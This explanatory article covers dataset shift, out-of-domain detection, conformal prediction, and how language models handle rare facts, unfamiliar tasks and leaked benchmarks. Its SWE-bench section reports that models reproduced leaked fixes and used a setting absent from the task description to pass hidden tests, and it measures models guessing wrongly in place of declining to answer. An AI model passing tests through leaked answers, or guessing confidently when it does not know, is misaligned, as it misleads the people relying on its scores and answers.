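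| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH removes some of the network's feature values and rescales the rest before computing a score. It was the best of these five detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and no method in the benchmark was best in every case. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors, which accounts for part of the gap between the two groups. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test sets mainly by content, and the gap there is smaller.

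Newer detectors do very well on far classes but still much worse on near ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists a ROC-AUC of 96.5% on far ImageNet classes for SCALE, a successor to ASH, but only 81.4% on near ones. The paper's own method counts how many of the network's internal values fall outside the range seen in similar training examples. It reached 95.1% on far classes and 78.6% on near ones with the same type of network, and up to 83.0% on near ones with a transformer. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on a model trained on both images and text. It scored 96.7% on textures, a far set, and 84.2% on one of the two near sets. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had already reached 82.2% on near classes by combining ASH with data augmentation.

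These results also depend on how developers trained the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared a design and training images but were trained with different methods. Detection improved with the networks' ordinary accuracy up to the level of the standard version, then declined slightly above that. The best detector for one network could be mediocre for another, so developers should test a detector on the network they will use it with.

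Krumpl and colleagues also found that some detectors mostly recognise difficult images. Maximum probability separated out-of-domain images from correctly classified ordinary images with a ROC-AUC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ordinary images with a ROC-AUC of only 67.7%. The nearest-neighbour detector's results were closer together, at 89.1% and 84.0%.

Known objects in an unfamiliar form cause similar confusion. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred images, drawings and other altered pictures of known ImageNet classes to the ordinary test images, most detectors' scores on near classes fell by more than ten points. The score for the maximum probability method fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Zhang and colleagues regard flagging such images as a mistake because the objects still belong to known classes. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% on the enlarged test set, so some of these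 flags would have been useful warnings.

### Gains that do not carry over

Developers can also fit a detector to examples of out-of-domain inputs, but it may learn to recognise those particular examples. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this with two tests of each fitted detector. The usual test used new images from an out-of-domain dataset that had also supplied images for fitting, while the stricter test used an out-of-domain dataset that had been left out of fitting entirely.

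The table shows the ROC-AUC for a linear detector fitted to the network's features. The last row shows a score that needs no out-of-domain examples. It divides the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all classes, and then takes the logarithm.

| Detector and test | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted, familiar out-of-domain dataset | 98.9% | 94.5% |
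| Fitted, new out-of-domain dataset | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| No out-of-domain examples | 89.1% | 80.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector looked almost 14 points better than the simple score but was six points worse on new datasets. Fitting more flexible detectors inflated the results, but choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset, as many researchers do, did not.

### False alarms when out-of-domain inputs are rare

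The ROC-AUC ignores how rare out-of-domain inputs are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of them and only 5% of ordinary inputs, and 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-domain. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are out-of-domain and the detector catches 95. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, or 4,995. The share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

This detector would do better on near classes than any in the tables above. Its ROC-AUC is 99% if the scores of ordinary and out-of-domain inputs follow bell curves of equal width. The share of alarms that are correct rises to 16% if 1 input in 100 is out-of-domain, and to 68% if 1 in 10 is.

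Real detectors do much worse. The next table uses the bounding-box paper's average false-alarm rates for ImageNet, at thresholds that catch 95% of the out-of-domain images. The last column again assumes that 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-domain.

| Detector | Classes | Ordinary images flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Near | 65.7% | 0.14% |
| Maximum probability | Far | 51.5% | 0.18% |
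| Nearest neighbours | Near | 70.9% | 0.13% |
| Nearest neighbours | Far | 34.1% | 0.28% |
| SCALE | Near | 59.8% | 0.16% |
| SCALE | Far | 16.5% | 0.57% |

Flagging images at random would be right 0.10% of the time, so these alarms carry little information for near classes. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more out-of-domain images. For half of its alarms to be correct while it catches 95% of out-of-domain images, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,050 ordinary images.

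The harm from a low share of correct alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. With the 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital would repeat about 54 blood tests for every bad input found, which may be acceptable, but a car that braked sharply 54 times for every truly unfamiliar input would be dangerous. Adding a second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Requiring both to agree would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.9% to 27% but lower the detection rate to 90%. Detectors that use features from the same network are unlikely to make independent errors.

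### Can any detector work in general?

No detector can work for every kind of out-of-domain input. A detector trained only on ordinary inputs has to accept some region of possible inputs as ordinary, and out-of-domain inputs may fall inside it. For example, if patients with a third condition have the same distribution of scores as ordinary patients, no detector that uses only the score can do better than guessing.

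In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They note that some of the assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results about detection become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of training examples that is enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the problem. They also give algorithms for the learnable cases. Detection is therefore possible in more settings, but developers may not know in advance how many examples their own problem needs.

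*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical objection. Probability scores measure whether a classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

Their experiments show both kinds of failure. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not learned features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's ROC-AUC was only 53.7%. On ImageNet, the classifier's predictions were uncertain for ordinary photographs that contain several objects, and probability scores could barely distinguish these photographs from out-of-domain images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, detectors based on logits or probabilities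 accepted more than 60% of out-of-domain images on average across 14 networks.

Li and colleagues also examine several proposed remedies:

- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as out-of-domain but not hamsters and mice.
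- Training a network to be unsure about a set of out-of-domain images improved detection on most test sets. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes.
- Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters helped less as the training set grew, because more data reduces this uncertainty even if none of it resembles the out-of-domain inputs.
- Combining distance and probability scores helped on some datasets but not consistently.

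Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks trained on more varied images were better at detecting out-of-domain images. To estimate how much further detection could improve, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both ordinary and out-of-domain images. Even with features from the largest network, its ROC-AUC was more than five points below perfect on a difficult ImageNet test. They call this error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

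The argument is strongest for classes that closely resemble the training classes, where benchmark results are also weak. Detectors can still be useful for blank images, broken sensors or very different objects, which developers can test for in advance.

### Testing a stream for change

Looking at many cases together can reveal a shift that no single case would show. A two-sample test compares old cases with recent ones and calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur if both samples came from the same distribution.

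The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number. For every possible score, it compares the shares of old and new patients below that score, and takes the largest difference. If the new scanner adds 1 to every score, the true difference is about 24 percentage points. With 10,000 old scores and 100 new ones, chance alone produces a difference above 14 points in 5% of comparisons, so 100 patients would usually be enough to reveal the change.

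Images have too many values for such a direct comparison. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested ways of first reducing each image to fewer numbers. Across the shifts tested, the best method was to run an already trained classifier on both samples and compare its outputs. With ten classes, for example, a developer can run one test per output and report a shift if any of the ten differences would be that large by chance less than 0.5% of the time. Using 0.5% for each test instead of 5% keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

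This method can miss changes that don't affect the outputs, such as a stricter definition of a disease. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A hospital that runs one test a day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

### Why a detected shift may be harmless

A statistical test can detect a shift without showing whether the shift makes the model less accurate. With a million old and a million new scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would usually detect the shift caused by an analyser that reads 0.01 too high, even though the screening test's error rate would rise by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

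A shift can even improve accuracy. In the earlier scanner example, the same new scores mean more errors if the scanner has changed but fewer if doctors are referring different patients. A two-sample test on the scores can't distinguish these two cases.

Rabanser and colleagues found that a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can help developers judge how harmful a shift is. Developers can ask experts to label some of the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, then check whether the model's answers are still right. This requires fewer labels than a large random sample, but it doesn't measure the model's overall accuracy, because the selected inputs are the most unusual ones.

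### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases from the original distribution.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of these cases exceeds. If accuracy is 84%, choose a threshold that 84% of the cases exceed.
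3. Compute the model's confidence on new, unlabelled cases.
4. Use the share above the threshold as the estimate of accuracy.

Across several datasets and kinds of shift, Garg and colleagues found the estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the share of correct answers after the shift. In the screening test, the original accuracy is 84.1% and the matching confidence threshold is 65.8%. For the new scores in the scanner example, the method estimates an accuracy of 85.3%. This is close to the true accuracy of about 86% if the referrals have changed. But if the scanner has changed, the true accuracy is 74%, so the estimate shows a small improvement when accuracy has dropped by ten percentage points.

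No formula that uses only the scores can avoid this, so a developer needs either a reason to rule out concept shift or some new labels. With correct diagnoses for 200 randomly chosen patients, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish 74% from 86%.

### Withholding an answer

A model can abstain by passing a doubtful case to a person or requesting more information. Suppose the screening test gives an answer only if its confidence is at least 80%. It then answers for 67% of patients, and its error rate among them is 6.8%, compared with 15.9% when it answers for everyone. The doctors must decide the other 33%, which are the hardest cases.

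Abstaining at low confidence doesn't protect against every unfamiliar input or shift. The model would still answer for a reading of 50. With the new scanner, the error rate among answered cases would rise from 6.8% to 17.7%, and the model would answer slightly more often than before. Developers can therefore combine confidence with a detector for out-of-domain inputs.

*An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* tests such combinations on systems for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue. The researchers artificially corrupted the inputs and rejected cases with suspicious detector scores or high uncertainty. This improved performance on corrupted data by 38% in the best case, but somebody still has to deal with the rejected cases. The study also found that detector scores from some components had little connection with errors in the whole system's output, so it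 matters where developers place a detector.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. Its developers choose the coverage, which is the share of cases whose set should contain the right answer. To get 90% coverage from a trained classifier, they can:

1. Set aside 99 labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration cases.
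2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer.
3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new case, include every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than the limit.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new case's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. Whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even for an inaccurate classifier, although its sets will be larger.

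In the screening test with many calibration patients, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 36%. About 14% of patients get both answers, "sick or healthy", and the rest get one. For 95% coverage, 31% would get both.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide much worse results in a small group, just as average accuracy can. The method also doesn't recognise out-of-domain inputs. For example, a reading of 50 gets a set containing only "sick", and a patient with a third condition can't get a correct set.

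### What weighting restores under shift

A shift breaks the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee depends on. In the screening test, the new scanner lowers coverage from 90% to 80%. Covariate shift can also break the guarantee. If nearly all new patients scored about 1.4, their prediction sets would contain only "sick", which is correct for 69% of patients with that score.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) replaces exchangeability with a weaker condition, weighted exchangeability. When developers compute the limit, they count each calibration case in proportion to its importance weight. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct.

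The method also gives the new case a weight and, as *JAWS* (2022) explains, assigns that weight to an infinitely high limit. If the 99 calibration cases have a total weight of 99 and the new case has a weight of 20, the new case holds 20/119, or 17%, of the total. That is more than the 10% of misses allowed, so the limit is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. For an input that is very rare in training, the guarantee can therefore hold but give the user no useful information.

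Weighting doesn't restore coverage after concept shift. With the new scanner, weighting would correct for the higher scores as if the patients had changed, and the old probabilities imply that such patients are easier to classify. The method would therefore make the prediction sets smaller, and coverage would drop further, from 80% to about 78%. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), the standard version of the method also requires that the deployment distribution not depend on the training data. This requirement can fail if a hospital uses the model's predictions to decide whom to screen next.

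Other versions relax some of these requirements. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends weighting to some changes in P(y given x). *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) describes a method by Gibbs and Candès that tracks how often recent sets missed the right answer and adjusts the coverage level for the next case. If the scanner changed, the sets would grow after a run of misses. But the hospital would need to learn the correct diagnoses soon after each prediction, and patients screened before the adjustment would get sets with too little coverage.

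## Do the same causes affect large language models?

Data bias, dataset shift and out-of-domain inputs all have counterparts in large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, but outsiders often can't tell which one caused an error. These models can write any text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. Their developers train them on a large share of the text on the public internet and often don't disclose which text they used.

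### What is the training distribution of a language model?

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, pretraining, it receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The input x is the text so far, and the label y is the token the writer used next. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. In a third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

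Each training stage has its own data, so there is no single P_train. In reinforcement learning, the data include the model's own attempts, so their distribution changes during training.

The support of the training distribution doesn't help much either. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so almost every long request is new word for word. Being new in this sense doesn't make most requests difficult. A model that has learned to multiply can do so with two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. To call a request "outside the training distribution", a researcher has to decide which differences matter, such as the topic, the language or the number of steps, and then needs access to the training data to check them.

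### Rare facts, tasks and languages

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as each factual question and its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with few relevant documents.

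A correlation alone would be weak evidence that scarcity causes the errors, because obscure facts might also be harder for other reasons. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), which presents a dataset for reasoning about rarely mentioned things, Kandpal and colleagues also found evidence of a causal relationship.

A fact that appears in few training documents is like a rare class with few examples. If it appears in 10 documents out of a billion, learning it barely changes the average loss. Larger models have reduced the problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that scale has improved average performance but that failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

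Pretraining also has a form of label error, because the label is whatever somebody wrote, true or not. If 70% of the passages that complete a statement repeat a common mistake, the model minimises its loss by giving the mistake a probability of 70%. Later stages of training can correct this only if their examples or scores favour the truth.

Frequency can matter even when a task requires no factual knowledge. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes tests of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models had to swap articles such as "the" with a neighbouring word. The researchers varied the direction of the swap and whether the ungrammatical text was the input or the output. Both the best and the worst results came from swaps with the preceding word, so the direction was not the main cause of the differences. A broader analysis related accuracy to the probability of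 the text, but probable inputs usually had probable outputs, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the two mattered.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about languages from newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers prepared 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages and generated 20 problems from each template. Native speakers adapted names, currencies and units but kept the arithmetic the same, so the calculations were equally hard in every language. To estimate how much training text each language has, the researchers used its number of pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining.

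A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of this number multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 (a log-odds increase of 0.77), which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68%. The gap was smaller for larger models and for models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion in English.

Formatting accounts for part of this gap. The models had to mark their final answer in a specified way, and the scoring software counted any answer it couldn't find as wrong. Models followed the instruction 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% of the time in Marathi. But the models also made more mistakes in less common languages when picking out the numbers in a problem and doing the intermediate steps.

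A few developers publish their pretraining data, which allows a more direct comparison. About 90% of the pretraining text for the OLMo models is English, and they were more accurate in English than in the other languages, by 41.7 percentage points for OLMo 2 and 25.0 for OLMo 3. For EuroLLM, with 50% English text, the difference was 7.0 points. Apertus, with 40% English text, was 20.7 points less accurate in English. However, its largest version scored only 23% in English, compared with the 75% expected for its size, so an unrelated fault may explain that result. Enevoldsen and colleagues also warn that these model families differ in more than their training text.

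### Events after the training cut-off

A model's pretraining text ends at some date, its training cut-off. If a country elects a new president after that date, the same question, "Who is the president?", has a new right answer, which is an example of concept shift. As with the stricter definition of a disease, nothing in the input shows that the answer has changed, so the model may give the old name with high confidence. A question about a product that came out after the cut-off is closer to an out-of-domain input, because the training text contains nothing about the product.

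A model probably has less knowledge of events shortly before its cut-off than of older ones, because people continue to write about an event for years. Suppose an event will eventually appear in 1,000 documents, 200 of them written in the first month. A model whose training text ends one month after the event can learn from at most 200 documents. Given the relationship that Kandpal and colleagues found, it should answer fewer questions correctly about that event than about an equally important older one.

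When the right answer to a question has changed since a model was trained, developers can use retrieval, which means letting the model search for recent documents and adding them to its input. The right answer given both the question and an accurate news article has not changed, so retrieval replaces concept shift with a change in the inputs, which a model that reads well can handle. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval also made accuracy on rare facts less dependent on the number of relevant training documents. Retrieval fails if the search finds a wrong or outdated document, or if the system doesn't search because the question looks easy.

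User requests can also change while the right answer to each one stays the same, which is called covariate shift. The formatting results give a simple example. If 10% of the problems are in Marathi and the rest in German, models mark their answer correctly about 93% of the time. If the share of Marathi rises to 50%, this falls to about 86%, although the models are unchanged. Requests may also become harder because a model has improved and people trust it with more difficult work, so its success rate can fall without the model getting worse.

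### Altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers can test whether a model depends on familiar problems by changing details that shouldn't matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and created 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. It reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models and presented this as evidence that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

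*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later re-tested 20 of the open-weight models and found weaker evidence. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for 100 questions is four percentage points, so a modest drop can easily be due to chance. After accounting for this and for the difficulty that each problem shares with its variants, the paper found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

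They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Five of the eight also showed no significant change with any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for computer code. But with only 100 original problems, the tests could miss a real drop of a few points.

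All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Enevoldsen and colleagues included newer ones, such as Qwen 3.5, and compared altered problems with the originals across 705 combinations of model and language. Accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the altered problems, and the more accurate models lost about as much as the others. The drop was largest in Russian, at 5.5 points. In English it was 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 4.0), so there may have been no drop. Their templates come from *GSM-Symbolic*, so larger numbers may explain part of the drop in this study too.

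These differences are small compared with the drop of more than ten points when researchers repeated the ImageNet test. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models. The results therefore support the claim that open-weight models depend slightly on familiar problems, but not the broader claim that language models can't reason.

### Reasoning outside known training data

Changing a published problem doesn't guarantee that the new version is unfamiliar, because a model may have learned from thousands of similar ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this uncertainty with models that the researchers trained from scratch in an artificial environment, so they knew the whole training distribution. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and varied three things:

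- the task, for example by requiring an operation that was not in the training data;
- the length, for example by requiring more steps;
- the format, for example by wording the same request differently.

Reasoning that worked on familiar cases became unreliable outside the training distribution. The researchers concluded that it reproduces patterns from the training data and is "a brittle mirage" beyond them.

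The experiment is good evidence about cause because the researchers controlled the data. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, which are trained on much of the internet and so on many operations, lengths and formats. A model trained on only a few artificial operations has had little opportunity to learn general methods, and a request far outside its training distribution can be well within a commercial model's.

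### Rapid gains on unfamiliar games

Results on deliberately unfamiliar tasks improved very quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test made of turn-based games that have no instructions and avoid language and outside knowledge. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. A model's score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical person.

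When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves, and the Standard version works the same way for every company's models.

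Some of the earlier failures came mostly from the test harness, not from unfamiliar games. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July because the official harness deleted its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. ARC Prize now also tests models on a harness with such features, called Provider Adapter, where GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. With no extra reasoning effort, it scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the Standard harness.

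The next table gives some of the later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are older tests in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
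| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result. The top scores are therefore probably not comparable with the 62.7% from the Standard harness.

One explanation for the gains is that models have become better at generalising, so they can work out rules they never met in training. The games behind the official scores are not public, so a model can't recall their solutions. ARC Prize also found from Astra's notes that the model turned each new game into a compact set of rules, which it used to keep track of objects and plan several moves ahead. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, whereas a model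 that tried moves until something worked would need many more.

The other explanation is that training now covers more tasks of this kind. The foundation published 25 of its games, and developers could train models on them, or on thousands of similar ones, with reinforcement learning. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still train on games of the same type. Success can also be narrow. In an early result reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a specially built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

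In the table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and almost the same score on ARC-AGI-2, but differ by 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. Sonnet may be much better at learning new rules, or its developers may have trained it more on interactive tasks. The harnesses may also differ. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing the training data.

The two explanations can both be true, because training on many different games could teach a model how to explore any game. Researchers need a new kind of task that appears after a model's training has ended to find out how far this ability extends. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The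 Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

The best language models now match or beat people on these games, which refutes the claim that language models in general fail on unfamiliar tasks of this type. Several cheaper or open models still solve almost none of the games.

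### Leaked test questions

If test questions and their answers get into the training data, which is called contamination, the test no longer measures how a model does on new cases. Suppose a model can fix 60% of new software bugs and 95% of bugs whose solutions it has already seen. If it has seen the solutions to 40% of the bugs in a test, it scores 74%, which partly hides its weakness on new bugs. Adding more questions from the same source wouldn't correct the score.

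This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of 500 programming tasks. Each task consists of a bug report from one of 12 public software projects and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the model's solution works. The original fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned models from three companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task in the test, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they must have seen some of the material in training. The audit doesn't show what share of the tasks had leaked or how much each model's score rose as a result.

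At least six software engineers also reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

These flaws make leaked information more useful to a model. A model without inside knowledge would struggle with at least 82 of the 500 tasks, so it would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that was required to pass the hidden tests but missing from the task description. The setting appeared in a later version of the software.

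OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that test were also broken.

Private questions offer better protection. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers of the older ARC tests report top scores only on questions outside the public set, to limit leaks and overfitting. Changing the numbers in a problem also helps, because a memorised answer will then usually be wrong. But Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that a model could still memorise the template behind the problems.

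### Do language models decline to answer?

Unlike the screening test, a language model can answer an unfamiliar question with "I don't know". Whether it does depends partly on how its answers are scored in training. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing is never worse than declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%.

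Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this behaviour with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions from many fields. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model guesses wrongly, out of those it can't answer correctly. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, and the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later, the rates were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's models have therefore improved, although Artificial Analysis has revised the test since 2025. When they can't answer correctly, they still guess more often than they decline.

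A model with a lower hallucination rate can still get a larger share of its answers wrong if it answers fewer questions correctly. Suppose a model with a rate of 59% answers 65% of the questions correctly. It would answer about 21% wrongly and decline 14%, so almost a quarter of its answers would be wrong. A model with a rate of 28% that answered only 40% correctly would answer 17% wrongly and decline 43%, so nearly 30% of its answers would be wrong.

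Current models also rank differently on accuracy than on an index that penalises wrong guesses. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but scores 46 on the index, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 54.

OpenAI itself reported a much lower hallucination rate, 4.2%, in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web. The 59% figure is for a later version, but such a large difference probably comes mainly from the questions used and how the rate is defined. If the rate is calculated as the share of all answers that are wrong, it will be low when most questions are easy, even if the model guesses almost every time it doesn't know the answer.

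## Can an error be traced to a single cause?

Outsiders often can't trace a language model's error to a single cause because they can't see its training data. Even developers who have all the data can struggle to do so, because data bias, dataset shift and out-of-domain inputs overlap, and two changes together can cause more errors than the sum of what each would cause alone.

### Where the causes overlap

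Class imbalance becomes label shift when class frequencies in training differ from those in use. For example, developers might train the screening test on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients when only 1% of the people screened are sick.

Errors on an underrepresented group can be attributed to data bias or to dataset shift. In the earlier example, the small group's scores are all one point lower, and the group makes up 5% of the training data. The model's error rate is 15.9% in the large group and 25.5% in the small one, which averages to 16.4% on the held-out test set. If the small group makes up half of the patients the model is used on, the average rises to 20.7%.

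The group may always have made up 50% of patients and the developers sampled badly, which is data bias. Or it may have grown from 5% to 50% after they collected the data, which is dataset shift. In both cases, the model makes the same errors and the developers need to retrain it on a sample with the right mix. Only dated records of earlier patients could show which happened.

An out-of-domain input can be the extreme case of covariate shift. Suppose 30% of a hospital's new patients are children. The importance weight of a child then depends on how many children were in the training data:

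| Share of children in training | Children among 1,000 training patients | Importance weight of a child |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 300 |
| None | 0 | No finite value |

No row marks a natural boundary between a rare patient and an out-of-domain one. The comparison doesn't cover patients with a third condition, because covariate shift assumes that one of the known answers is right for every patient.

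### Dividing a loss between two changes

Suppose the model trained on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients meets two changes at once. The hospital starts to screen the general population, of whom 1% are sick, and it buys the scanner that adds 1 to every score. The cut-off stays at 1. These are the accuracies with neither change, with one and with both:

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
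| Half of the patients are sick | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| 1% of the patients are sick | 84.1% | 50.5% |

The total loss is 33.7 percentage points before rounding. If prevalence changes first, the scanner accounts for all of the loss. If the scanner changes first, it accounts for 10.3 points and prevalence accounts for the other 23.4.

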